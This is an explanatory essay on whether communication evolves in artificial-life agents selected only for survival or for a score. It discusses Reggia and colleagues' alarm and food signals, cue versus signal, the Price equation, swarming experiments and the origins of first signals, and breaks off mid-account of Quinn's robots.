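# Communication in simulated agents selected for survival: side effect or objective

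## What it means to select for survival, and what counts as a signal

An evolutionary agent simulation is a computer program in which simulated individuals, called agents, live, die and leave slightly altered copies of themselves. Each agent has a controller, a program or small neural network that turns what the agent senses into actions. A genome passed from parent to child usually encodes the controller, and random mutations in the genome make controllers vary. A selection rule decides which agents leave copies, and over many generations the controllers that do well under that rule spread through the population.

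Since the early 1990s researchers have used such programs to study where communication comes from. Wagner, Reggia and colleagues (2003) point out in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* that animal communication left no useful fossil record. A simulation at least lets a researcher test what would happen under stated assumptions. The usual experiment starts with agents that do not communicate and watches whether they begin to. The selection rule matters a great deal. An experimenter can choose parents for how well they communicate, for how much they eat, or merely for being alive. If communication appears under the last rule, which does not directly reward it, something about staying alive must have produced it.

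### A small artificial world

Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2001), in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, built a simple world, a bounded grid of cells containing agents, food sites and predators. Each agent has a food store that it fills by eating and that the simulator drains at intervals. An agent dies when its store reaches zero, when a predator catches it, or when it reaches a maximum age. Predators do not evolve. They see in all directions, while an agent sees only a small region in front of it, so a predator can approach unseen from behind.

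The agents can already flee and forage. Only two bits of their genome can evolve, and both start switched off in every agent. An agent with the food bit on emits a signal when it arrives at a food site and walks toward other agents' food signals. An agent with the predator bit on emits a signal when it spots a new predator and moves away from the source of other agents' predator signals. Each signal conveys only its type and the sender's location. Signaling is risky because predators hear signals from farther away than they can see and turn toward them. A food signal may also attract competitors.

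When agents die, the simulator restores the population with children of the survivors. It picks two parents, copies each parent's genome into one child, flips each bit with a set probability, and places the children in the world. The experimenters then track what share of the population carries each bit.

### Three selection rules

Reggia and colleagues used a tournament to select parents. The program drew living agents without regard to their food, and the two with the most stored food became parents. In some runs it drew ten candidates. In others it drew only two, so both became parents however little food they had.

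In the tournament of ten, the program chooses parents using an explicit score, or fitness function, that the experimenter defines. The tournament of two is survival-only selection, in which every living agent is equally likely to become a parent (in this world, once it is four time steps old).

Tournament size strongly affects how much selection favors well-fed agents. In a large population with no ties, an agent with a median food store that is drawn into a tournament of ten becomes a parent only if at most one of the nine others has more food. The chance of that is 10 in 512, or about 2%. For an agent with more food than 90% of the population, the chance is about 77%, some forty times as high. In a tournament of two, both agents breed regardless of how much food they have.

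Selecting for a foraging score is different from selecting for survival, even though an agent must survive to be scored. Suppose an agent calls others to a food site and ends up with half of what it would have eaten alone. Under survival-only selection, the loss matters only if the agent later starves, whereas under the food score it lowers the agent's ranking at once. The same is true when an agent abandons a meal to flee from a false alarm. Many studies described as being about survival actually select on food eaten.

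Animals need food to produce offspring, and Reggia and colleagues expected better-fed animals to compete better for mates. They therefore used an agent's food store as a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for breeding success. Proxies can lead to specification gaming, where agents score well on the stated measure without doing what it was meant to capture. If an experimenter rewarded the number of alarm calls, for instance, agents might call constantly, whether or not a predator was near. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes of such surprises from experiments with evolving programs.

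A score can also reward communication directly. In a 1995 model by Levin that Wagner and colleagues describe, one agent encodes an internal state as a signal and a partner guesses the state. The sender's fitness rises with the accuracy of the guess, and the model includes no feeding or fleeing. Each generation, offspring of the best third replace the other two thirds.

Survival-only selection is a special case of natural selection. Futuyma (2004) insists in *The Nature of Natural Selection* that natural selection is differential reproductive success and not merely survival. In a survival-only simulation, the program handles reproduction, so agents that live longer leave more offspring on average. With a constant population of N agents and d deaths per time step, each living agent can expect d/N children per step, so an agent that lives L steps leaves L × d/N children on average. The mean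 lifespan is N/d, so an agent that lives that long leaves one child on average, and one that lives twice as long leaves two (the minimum breeding age shifts these figures slightly). Apart from luck in the draw, only lifespan affects how many children an agent has.

Under the remaining kind of rule, reproduction is an event in the simulated world, like eating, and the program neither scores agents nor picks parents. In *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995), survival and reproduction depend on how well agents find resources and on their internal metabolism. In NoiseWorld, the world of *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016), two agents reproduce when they come close to each other. The experimenter still writes the physics, which suits some agents better than others.

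Such a world need not reward long life either. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, illustrates selection without any difference in survival, using balls on a screen that never die. In each generation, every blue ball adds two copies of itself and every red ball adds one. Starting from one ball of each colour, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones after five generations.

*Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) treats these choices as a spectrum, from models with no explicit cost function to models whose cost function includes features of the communication system, such as pressure for a small vocabulary. The review argues that agents without an explicit cost function have more autonomy and a better chance of evolving a system the modeller did not expect. That is plausible, though "no fitness function" can overstate how little the modeller specifies. In *Genesis*, Sharma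 (2026) presents a platform for evolution without a fitness function, but the program selects survivors by Pareto dominance, in which one agent beats another if it is at least as good on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, and better on at least one of them. No single number ranks the agents, but someone chose the traits to measure, so *Genesis* falls between models with an explicit fitness score and models without one.

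### Cue and signal

Agents can react to one another without communicating, at least as most evolutionary biologists use the word. In 2003, the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that changes how others behave, evolved because it does so, and works because the receivers evolved to respond. Stegmann (2013) presents this definition alongside its rivals in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*.

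Stegmann (2005), in *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals*, traces how the conditions accumulated. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had proposed in 1978 that a signal changes another animal's behaviour to the sender's benefit. But a hare that speeds up until the fox gives up the chase does that too, and the hare has simply outrun the fox. In 1995 Maynard Smith and Harper therefore required that the act evolved because of its effect on behaviour. Then came the stags. Rival red deer roar at each other until one retreats, and if roaring does not settle the matter they may lock heads and push. Pushing moves the rival and evolved to do so, but it works by force, whereas a roar works only through a brain and ears that evolved to respond. The 2003 definition counts the roar and leaves out the push. It also leaves out camouflage, since no animal can evolve a response to something it fails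 to detect. (Stegmann doubts that the stags show the need for the extra condition, because a stag that slides backwards while still pushing has not changed its behaviour at all.)

A cue is a feature or act that others use as information although it did not evolve to inform them. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, which makes it a signal, but it also provides a cue. The rattle's click rate rises with the snake's body temperature, and California ground squirrels are more vigilant when they hear the rattle of a warm snake, which is more agile and so more dangerous. The click rate is a cue for the squirrels because it did not evolve to advertise temperature. In *The evolution of communication*, Scott-Phillips classifies interactions by whether the act, the reaction, or both evolved for the interaction. If both did, the act is a signal. If only the reaction did, the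 act is a cue, and if only the act did, it is coercion.

In a simulated world, an agent that stops to eat gives a cue to any agent that has evolved to approach motionless neighbours. If having others nearby then protects the eater from predators, and agents evolve to stand still for longer because it attracts others, standing still has become a signal. There may be no exact moment when this happens. *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry* (2019) distinguishes cues from signals by which evolutionary force predominated in shaping the trait. By this test, an ant's body shape is a cue to predators, while the same shape in a spider that mimics the ant is a signal.

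Referential signals concern the world outside the sender. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and listeners respond appropriately even when they have not seen the predator. The food and predator calls in Reggia and colleagues' simulated world are simple examples of referential signals.

In *An investigation into the evolution of communicative behaviors*, Di Paolo objects to building evolution into the definition of communication, because doing so mixes description with explanation. Biologists define wings as appendages for flying and explain separately why flying is advantageous. If the definition of communication already includes a benefit, nobody can ask whether communication arose in some other way. If a group of animals killed themselves after one of them called, Di Paolo would still want to describe that as communication.

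The objection is fair, and it is strongest when a trait's history can't be recovered. In a simulation, the experimenter can record the whole history and rerun it with the calls silenced to check whether they "evolved because of" their "effect on others". The definition also excludes accidental effects, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and it could be extended to signals that individuals learn.

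### Two senses of by-product

Suppose a simulation selects parents only for being alive, and alarm calls spread because callers and their relatives escape more predators. The calls are a by-product of the experimenter's rule, because it doesn't directly reward calling. They are still signals in the full sense, because they evolved through their effect on listeners.

Now suppose that agents make a noise when they chew, and that others evolve to walk toward it. The noise is a by-product of eating. It informs the listeners but did not spread for that reason, so it remains a cue. The textbook summary *Chapter 1 Summary*, from Oxford University Press, uses "by-product" for stimuli that arise from some function other than communication. An experiment that never scores signalling can produce either signals or cues, and a recording of informative noises is not enough to tell which it produced.

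The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully (Sober 2010, *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*). Selection of a trait requires only that individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and the trait may contribute nothing to that fitness (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*).

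Sober uses a child's toy to illustrate the difference between "selection of" and "selection for". In Luque's description, the toy has four stacked platforms with holes that get narrower toward the bottom. When you shake it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and these also happen to be green. Because size lets the balls through, there is selection for smallness, which also results in selection of green balls. Luque objects that the toy only sorts and leaves out reproduction. This is true, and it matters for worlds where agents reproduce at different rates, but we can still distinguish the trait that causes selection from one that accompanies it.

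The two-bit genome shows why the difference between selection for a trait and selection of it matters when studying signals. Each bit controls both sending and receiving. An agent that hears alarms gains a warning, while an agent that sounds one may attract a predator. The predator bit could therefore spread because listening helps, and calling would spread with it even if it only harmed the caller. In that case there would be selection for listening but only selection of calling. Counting the agents with the bit could not distinguish this case from one where calling itself helped. Reggia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine separating sending from receiving.

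Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one was selected for. Elliott Sober replied that this is an ordinary causal question, which biologists answer by intervening. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. A biologist could muffle the noise while the heart keeps pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see how the animals fare. Geneticists do much the same when they knock out one of two linked genes.

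In a simulation, the corresponding method is ablation, in which the experimenter switches off or scrambles one part, such as the signal channel, to see what it contributes. The ablation must change nothing else. If silenced agents also save the energy they would have used to call, the comparison mixes the effect of the signal with the effect of the saved energy. Sharma uses a sham control to handle a similar problem in agents that secrete a chemical into their surroundings. The sham agents perform the act and use the resources it requires, but the program doesn't add the chemical to the environment.

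## How the selection rule decides whether signalling spreads

A gene for signalling spreads if the agents that carry it leave more copies of themselves than the agents that lack it. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, turned this idea into an equation. Its simplest form is:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is any measurable trait, and w is an agent's fitness, the number of agents it contributes to the next time step. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness and negative if they tend to have lower.

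When generations overlap, fitness has to include survival. Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, define it as births minus deaths, plus one. An agent that survives a time step without breeding has a fitness of 1, one that dies childless has 0, and one that survives and has one child has 2.

Let z be 1 for agents that carry a gene and 0 for those that don't, as in the simplest case in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. The mean of z is then p, the share of agents that carry the gene, and the covariance between z and fitness is p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ and w₀ are the mean fitness of carriers and non-carriers. If half the population carries the gene, and mean fitness is 1.01 for carriers and 0.99 for non-carriers, the share of carriers rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, in one step.

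The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The transmission term includes mutation.

The trait can be anything. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives eye colour and mating behaviour as examples, and notes that a trait's association with fitness may be positive, negative or absent. So under a selection rule that doesn't refer to signals, a signalling gene can still spread if signallers tend to have more of whatever earns offspring, or disappear if they tend to have less.

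Some critics call the equation vacuous. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer, and that the equation defines selection without predicting its course. Finding out whether alarm calls will spread in a given world requires running the simulation and counting births and deaths.

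### One world, four tournaments

Reggia and colleagues did this in 2001 with the grid world of food sites and predators described above, which measured 60 by 60 cells. Agents and predators could see three cells away and hear signals from six cells away. Each of the two signal bits flipped with probability 0.003 at birth. The experimenters ran each setting 15 times, usually for 100,000 steps, and averaged the results over the last 30,000.

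An initial experiment removed all food and predators, which made signals useless. Mutation alone then brought each bit to about half the population. A share well below 50% in the other experiments therefore means selection worked against the signal.

The clearest comparison used 200 agents, 20 predators and eight food sites of 200 units each. Reggia and colleagues disabled food signals, so agents could evolve only the alarm, and varied only the size of the tournament that picks parents. A tournament of two is again survival-only selection. With three candidates, the program rejects only the one with the least food. An agent with a median food store is rejected only if both rivals have more, so it breeds in three out of four tournaments.

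| Tournament size | Share of agents signalling | Mean food store (signallers / silent) | Starved, per 1,000 agents per step (signallers / silent) | Caught by predators, per 1,000 agents per step (signallers / silent) | Share fleeing (signallers / silent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 14 / 12 | 6.5 / 4.7 | 9.0 / 11.5 | 33% / 14% |
| 3 | 22% | 13 / 15 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 9.0 / 9.7 | 28% / 16% |
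| 5 | 8% | 12 / 15 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 23% / 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 10 / 15 | 5.8 / 5.4 | 9.1 / 9.5 | 21% / 16% |

Alarm signallers took over under survival-only selection and almost vanished under a tournament of ten. The most striking drop came between two and three candidates, where turning away the hungriest of three cut signallers from 95% of the population to 22%.

Reggia and colleagues attribute this to the time signallers spend running away. An agent that hears an alarm leaves its food and flees, whether or not the predator was coming for it. In every row of the table, predators catch signallers less often, but signallers starve more often. Under survival-only selection, signalling prevents more deaths from predators than it causes from hunger. In a larger tournament, an agent that has escaped with a half-empty food store is likely to lose to a better-fed rival.

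The food stores are weaker evidence for this than they look. The rarer type has the smaller mean store in every row, so being rare may itself lower the figure, and with a tournament of two the rarer type is the silent one. The simulator's averaging could be the cause, since its sample output prints a mean of zero for a type with no living members, and including those zeros would lower a rare type's average. The starvation rates come from total deaths, so they do not have this problem.

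Results from a world with only one food site also support the explanation. Most agents there do not know where the food is, so fleeing rarely interrupts a meal. A tournament of ten no longer suppressed alarms when parents were neighbours, and about half the population signalled when parents came from anywhere.

The experiment doesn't show whether signalling would persist under a tournament of ten in a population already full of signallers, because every run began without signalling. The table gives some reason to think it might, since signallers had the larger mean store in the one population where they were common.

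*A Simulation Environment for Evolving Multiagent Communication*, an earlier technical report by Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2000), gives sample output from a run in which selection by food score outweighed heavy losses to predators. The run used a tournament size of ten and 32 food sites of 50 units each. Predators caused 71% of the 267,830 deaths, yet 197 of the 198 agents alive at the end had both signals switched off. The report adds that a user can change the score by editing a single function, and suggests counting successful escapes from predators instead of food.

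Reggia and colleagues conclude only that the two rules can lead to different outcomes, not that one is better. In this world, whether alarms evolved depended on the choice of food stores as a proxy.

Recent work still combines survival with a score. *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (2026) tracks energy and fitness separately. An agent starts with 100 units of energy, loses 0.1 per time step plus another 0.1 whenever it moves, and dies at zero. Food adds 50 to its energy and 10 to its fitness score, and poison subtracts the same amounts. Energy lost through living and moving does not affect the score. An agent that keeps moving and never eats therefore dies after 500 of the generation's 1,000 steps with a score of 0, the same score as an agent that eats one poison item and then one food item. Each agent also carries a beacon that can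 display its energy to others, but the agent does not control the display, so it is a cue rather than an evolved signal.

### How small an advantage was enough

The table allows a rough check of the survival-only case. Adding the two causes of death gives 0.0162 deaths per step for each silent agent and 0.0155 for each signaller. Both types are equally likely to become parents, so their fitness differs only by the difference in deaths, 0.0007. The population stays constant, so mean fitness is 1. If that difference also held in an evenly split population, the share of signallers would rise by 0.25 × 0.0007 = 0.000175 per step, or about one percentage point over an average lifetime of 65 steps.

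Silent agents never disappear because mutation keeps producing them. Births replace deaths, so there are about 0.0155 births per agent per step, and each child has a 0.003 chance of a flipped alarm bit. In a population of signallers, new silent agents therefore appear at a rate of 0.0155 × 0.003 = 0.0000465 per agent per step. Selection removes them at a rate of 0.0007 times their share of the population. The two rates balance when that share is 0.0000465 / 0.0007, or about 7%.

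The simulations gave 5%. The published death rates are given to only four decimal places, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0009, which puts the predicted share anywhere from 9% down to 5%. The observed figure is at the edge of that range, so the fit is loose, but it suggests that a small difference in death rates, acting alone against mutation, can produce a population in which nearly everyone signals.

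Another selection rule could probably reverse the outcome, because a difference of 0.0007 is only about 4.5% of the birth rate. Any rule that reduces signallers' births by one in 22 cancels their survival advantage, and a preference for well-fed parents can easily do that.

The advantage also depends on how common signallers are, because a signaller benefits only if others are close enough to hear. In the table, when signallers are rare, their total death rate is within 0.0001 of that of silent agents. Reggia and colleagues calculate that with 25 signallers scattered at random over the grid, the nearest one is about six cells away, at the limit of hearing. With 50, it is four cells away.

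Mutation probably accounts for most of the early spread of alarms in a population of 200 initially silent agents. If signalling makes no difference while it is rare, mutation at this rate brings the number of signallers to 25 within about 3,000 steps, a small part of a run. This is possible because a single mutation supplies both a finished signal and the right response to it. The first steps are much harder when evolution has to build the two separately.

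### Crowding, food and neighbours

Agent density mattered, as this reasoning would suggest. In a world with 20 predators, eight rich food sites and survival-only selection, populations of 50 or fewer signalled no more than mutation alone would produce. With 100 agents or more, silent agents almost vanished and about 90% of the population used both signals. Under a tournament of ten, dense populations kept the food signal but lost the predator alarm. At 250 agents, over 90% signalled food and fewer than 10% signalled predators.

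Under survival-only selection, three or four predators on the whole grid were enough to make alarms advantageous, and with a dozen, at least 90% of agents used them. Under a tournament of ten, no more than 10% of agents used alarms, however many predators Reggia and colleagues added.

Whether food signalling spreads depends more on how the food is distributed than on the selection rule, because a caller has to share what it has found. Reggia and colleagues spread 1,600 units of food over different numbers of sites in a world without predators. With a single site, signalling made no difference, and about half the agents signalled. With four to 16 sites, nearly all signalled, because the sites were hard to find and held enough food for several agents. With 40 or more sites, fewer than half signalled, because agents could easily find food alone and callers attracted competitors to sites that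 held little food.

The same trade-off appeared when the size of the sites changed. With eight sites of at least 100 units each, practically every agent came to signal food, however the program selected parents. With only ten units per site, 32% signalled under survival-only selection and 24% under a tournament of ten. The rule made more difference with 56 sites. Survival-only selection favoured signalling when those sites held between roughly 100 and 400 units each, while a tournament of ten with parents drawn from anywhere never favoured it.

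With eight rich sites, adding 20 predators lowered the share of food signallers by only about five percentage points, even though predators can hear food signals.

Reggia and colleagues compare these results with animals. Most social vertebrates give some kind of alarm when a predator attacks. Food calls are uncommon in birds and mammals, and are associated with rich food patches that are hard to find. The match is encouraging, but it does not test the model against any particular species.

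Signalling also spread in much sparser populations when agents bred locally. In the runs described so far, parents could come from anywhere on the grid and children appeared at random places. In other runs, the program picked one parent at random, took its nearest neighbour as the other, and put each child within three cells of its own parent. With only 25 agents on the grid, about 75% then signalled predators and 70% signalled food. With eight sites of ten units each, local breeding raised the share of food signallers from 32% to 89% with two candidates, and from 24% to 66% with ten.

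Part of the reason is that food calls bring signallers together at food sites, where they are close enough to hear each other. Reggia and colleagues add that a signaller's nearest neighbour is often another signaller, so two signallers breed together more often than chance would predict. In a population they held at 25% signallers, 31% of signallers' nearest neighbours were signallers.

That figure does not show by itself that signallers have more children. If silent agents also had mostly silent neighbours, the two effects could cancel out. But agents in a crowd have another advantage, because the program seldom picks a loner, who is seldom anyone's nearest neighbour, as the second parent. So even with two candidates, this version does not select strictly on survival, since standing near others also leads to more offspring. Food signals correlate with crowding, and crowding correlates with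 births, which a reader of the rule could miss.

Placing children near their parents also surrounds agents with relatives, and helping relatives can spread a gene even when it harms the helper. Reggia and colleagues propose separating the two effects by placing children in clusters near agents that are not their parents.

### What two bits leave out

The study explains when a working signal spreads, but it explains little about where signals come from. The designers decided what each signal means, when an agent sends it and how a listener responds, and evolution only switched the whole signalling system on or off.

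One bit controls both sending and receiving, which also rules out agents that listen without calling. Reggia and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable where calling makes the caller safer, as it does in meerkats, or where it helps close relatives. They expect a silent listener to do better than a caller among unrelated competitors. If so, the 95% in the table results partly from how the genome was built.

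An agent that hears an alarm always flees, even if it is starving and the caller is barely within earshot. Reggia and colleagues suggest letting starving agents ignore distant alarms. Such agents would lose fewer meals, and selection on the food score might then suppress alarms less or not at all. Real animals have other ways to stay safe without giving up food, such as feeding in groups.

### Energy instead of a score

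A later experiment removed both restrictions and used no score. Witkowski and Ikegami (2016), in *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, put about 200 agents in a three-dimensional space. A small neural network controls each agent's movement and the strength of the signal it broadcasts. The networks' connection weights evolve, so sending and responding can change separately.

The agents can't sense food directly. Their six sensors detect only other agents' signals, up to 100 units away in a space 600 units on each side. An agent gains energy near the food source, and gains less the farther away it is. At each step, it uses 0.01 units of energy to move and up to 0.001 to signal, depending on the signal's strength. A newborn has 2 units. An agent that reaches 10 produces a mutated copy of itself and loses 8 units, and an agent that reaches zero dies.

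What earns offspring is therefore energy, neither survival alone nor a rank in a tournament. The simulator still intervenes, raising or lowering the cost of living to keep the population between 150 and 250. (The printed energy formula gives the signalling cost the opposite sign from the movement cost, which would make signalling save energy. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes signalling as an expense.)

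The agents evolved to swarm. Their average distance from the food fell to between about 50 and 300 units, while in control runs without signals it stayed around 400. Newborns appeared at random places, so the clusters did not come from children staying near their parents. The swarming agents had networks that made them spin rapidly on the spot when incoming signals were strong. Spinning kept them close to their neighbours, so they ate too if some of those neighbours had found food. When the experimenters switched the signals off, the swarm broke up at once.

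This is good evidence that the agents used the signals, but weaker evidence that they evolved to send them. Silencing everyone also removed the agents' only sensory input. The signal was also present from the beginning, and its strength stayed mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 of the maximum and tended to fall over evolutionary time. The agents clearly evolved a response to the signal, but an emission that shows where an agent is, and that others have evolved to approach, could be just a cue.

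Witkowski and Ikegami then tested whether signalling benefited the sender. They silenced five agents from a swarming population by changing only the connections to their signal output, leaving their other behaviour the same. The silent agents saved a little energy and still followed the others. After about 200,000 steps, their descendants had replaced the entire population and the swarm was gone. Signalling later returned, after a delay that varied between runs.

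Witkowski and Ikegami argue that silence didn't take over in the original runs because ordinary mutations are small. They lower the signal a little at a time, and a swarm whose signal has become too weak finds less food and loses out to other swarms. They describe this as a limited case of selection between groups and do not analyse it in detail. The Price equation can express the idea because, as Gardner explains, the covariance divides into a part within groups and a part between them. Quieter agents save energy and leave more offspring than others in their swarm, but louder swarms may do better than quieter ones. The experiment with five silent agents shows that the advantage within swarms can outweigh the one between them when silence arrives all at once.

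Signals may not be necessary for swarming. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, evolved foragers that sense each other directly and have no signal to send. In their world, the presence of another forager is a cue that food may be nearby. When the experimenters removed the food, the foragers gathered into swarms, and those with the least food in store gathered most strongly.

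### Large worlds without a score

By 2025 such worlds had become much larger. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran populations of over 60,000 agents on grids of more than a million cells. The program does not score agents or choose parents. Agents need water, energy and biomass (the material their bodies are made of), and an agent that has collected enough can choose to reproduce. The child receives a mutated copy of its parent's neural network. Agents die when lack of resources, old age or attacks use up their health.

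Complex behaviour did evolve. On maps with a beach, agents that wandered inland died there and left their biomass on land. In one run, agents without a sense of direction kept wandering inland until the water held too little biomass to support them, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a built-in compass learned over generations to walk inland, eat and return to the water. This happened in every run of the main beach experiment on grids of 256 by 256 cells or larger. In another set of runs, agents that could see killed a target in about 75% of their attacks.

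But these agents have almost no way to signal. They can rest, move, attack, eat and reproduce, and none of these actions makes a sound or leaves a mark for others. The closest thing they have to a signal is a heritable colour, which other agents with vision can see within a seven-by-seven patch of cells. Bejjani and colleagues note that this could in theory let agents tell types apart, so colour might evolve into a marker of type. It could not serve as an alarm or a food call, because an agent keeps the same colour all its life.

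The absence of calls in this world therefore does not show whether survival favours them. Selection needs variation, and if no agent can call, z is 0 for all of them and the covariance is 0 whatever the population size. Vision does supply cues. Agents that could see almost never formed the dense clusters that sometimes appeared among blind ones, and Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the sighted agents may have evolved to avoid each other.

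Two simulations from 2026 give agents a channel for communication. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, 512 agents live on a grid of reacting chemicals. At each step an agent moves, secretes or stays idle, and it senses the concentrations around it, so one agent's secretion can affect what another does. The program rejects offspring whose metabolic cost is above a limit, prunes lineages that crowd out the others, and brings back stored genomes when novelty runs low. There is no fitness function, but an agent can still gain a place in the population by being unusual.

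*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) simulates a grid with room for 10,000 cells, each with its own neural network. Cells secrete chemicals and sense them in eight directions. The rate of secretion rises with a cell's energy, up to a limit, and with an inherited trait called chemical affinity, so a cell could use the chemicals to infer something about which neighbours are well fed. Ge and Cheng did not test whether the chemicals have a function.

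Affinity could spread in this world for a reason other than signalling. A cell also gains energy when all eight of its neighbours have an affinity similar to its own, so the trait that controls secretion can covary with fitness even if no cell ever responds to the chemicals.

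## How a first signal arises in a population that does not signal

When different genes control sending and responding to signals, neither behaviour seems able to evolve first, because each is useless without the other. In Reggia and colleagues' grid world, a single mutation supplied both.

### Why silence is stable

Suppose one agent finds food and can either call or stay silent, while its neighbour can either ignore calls or listen for them and come. Calling lowers the finder's fitness by 1 unit, and listening lowers the neighbour's by 1. If the finder calls and the neighbour comes, each gains 3, perhaps because two agents feed more safely than one. The table gives the finder's payoff first and the neighbour's second.

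| | Neighbour ignores calls | Neighbour listens |
|---|---|---|
| Finder stays silent | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Finder calls | −1, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a population where no agent calls or listens, every agent scores 0. A mutant that calls scores −1, and so does a mutant that listens. Selection removes both, so silence is evolutionarily stable, even though every agent would be better off if they all communicated. Blythe says in the abstract of a talk that natural selection will not produce a signal or a response that reduces fitness on its own unless the other already exists.

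With the same numbers, if a share q of neighbours already listens, a caller scores 3q − 1 on average, which is more than 0 once q exceeds one third. Likewise, listening raises an agent's score once more than a third of finders call. Something other than communication therefore has to make either calling or listening common first. If calling carried no penalty, however, callers would score 0 in a silent population, the same as everyone else, and could become common by chance.

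Rewarding the two agents as a team does not remove the problem. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, analyse a team in which a speaker sees which of several equally likely states the world is in and a listener has to guess it. A correct guess earns the team 1 point. The speaker can either send a signal or do other work worth u points. With four states and u = 0.25, a team that communicates perfectly earns 1 point, while a team that never signals earns 0.5 on average, half from the work and half from lucky guesses.

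If a mutation makes the speaker signal some of the time, the team gives up the 0.25 on those occasions and earns only what the listener's guesses bring in. It then beats the silent teams only if the listener guesses right more than half the time when the speaker signals. A first signal that raised the listener's accuracy from the 25% expected by chance to 40% would lower the team's score, and selection would remove it.

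### Two ways out

*How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways around the problem that biologists have described. In ritualization, an animal first does something useful that also happens to be informative. Others evolve to respond to this cue, and the act then evolves to make better use of their response. For instance, animals that urinated as they left their territory marked its edge by accident, and urine later became a boundary signal.

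In sensory manipulation, the receiver's response exists before the signal. Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* locate prey by its vibrations. Courting males vibrate the water by moving their legs rapidly, and one explanation is that this signal evolved because it triggered the females' existing response to prey.

The model's conditions for manipulation are stricter than those for ritualization. In ritualization, the animal that produces the cue must already benefit from the act, since otherwise the act would not exist. But in manipulation, an animal may not benefit when something new sets off its response, and if it loses by reacting, selection can weaken the reaction. Scott-Phillips and colleagues also describe a third route that may be open only to humans, who can make it obvious that they are trying to communicate.

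Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested both routes to a first signal. Their agents live on a grid and leave offspring in proportion to the food they eat, so they are selected for foraging success. Each agent has a light, and four inherited numbers determine how often it moves, how consistently it heads for other agents' lights, how often it uses its own light, and how closely the light tracks the presence of food. When all four numbers started at zero, communication did not evolve in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although agents would have benefited from it.

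The experimenters then started the agents with either the signal or the response to it. In some runs, agents already lit up on food but did not move. In others, they already moved toward lights but never turned on their own lights. Communication could now evolve, and it did so more readily when agents started with the signal.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips attribute much of this difference between the two routes to how much the missing behaviour helps an agent by itself. An agent that starts to move finds more food even if nobody signals, whereas an agent that starts to use its light gains nothing until others follow it. To test this explanation, they gave agents with brighter lights the food that equally mobile agents would have found by wandering. The difference was then no longer statistically significant.

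Results from this world should be read with some caution for two reasons. In the runs that started from zero, mobility never rose above 0.1, which is odd if agents find more food by wandering. Agents also see only the lights of agents with exactly the same four numbers. This rule keeps out cheats, but a new mutant has nobody to communicate with until it has offspring, so signalling may be harder to start here than in most worlds.

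### Coordination without a channel

Both routes depend on behaviour that has a use outside communication. Quinn (2001) objected in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* that earlier simulations ruled such behaviour out. Their agents had signals that served no other function and a separate sense that detected only those signals. Neither could be useful before communication existed, so the models could not explain why either was there.

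Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited* (2011), criticise an early model by MacLennan for supplying eight states of the world, eight correct responses and eight ready-made symbols for agents to match up. Such a model can show how agents come to agree on a code, but it assumes what an account of origins has to explain.

Quinn gave the agents no communication channel. They were simulated round robots with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which had a range of just under 5 cm. Each pair had ten seconds to move 25 cm from its starting point without colliding or moving out of sensor range of each other. Neither robot could sense which way the other was facing, and a robot that simply drove off would lose its partner. One had to lead and the other had to follow, but nothing determined in advance which robot would lead.

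Both partners received the same score for the distance covered, with deductions for separation and collisions. Each robot's fitness was its average score over 90 trials with different partners. The score did not reward survival or signalling.

In 27 of 30 runs, the robots evolved to do this almost perfectly. Quinn traced one run in detail. By about generation 20, the robots just drove straight ahead. This earned some points, because the pair's midpoint moved, but the partners soon lost each other. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved to avoid collisions by stopping, turning or backing off. Two robots that met head-on would then get stuck in a stalemate, each repeatedly driving forward and backing off.

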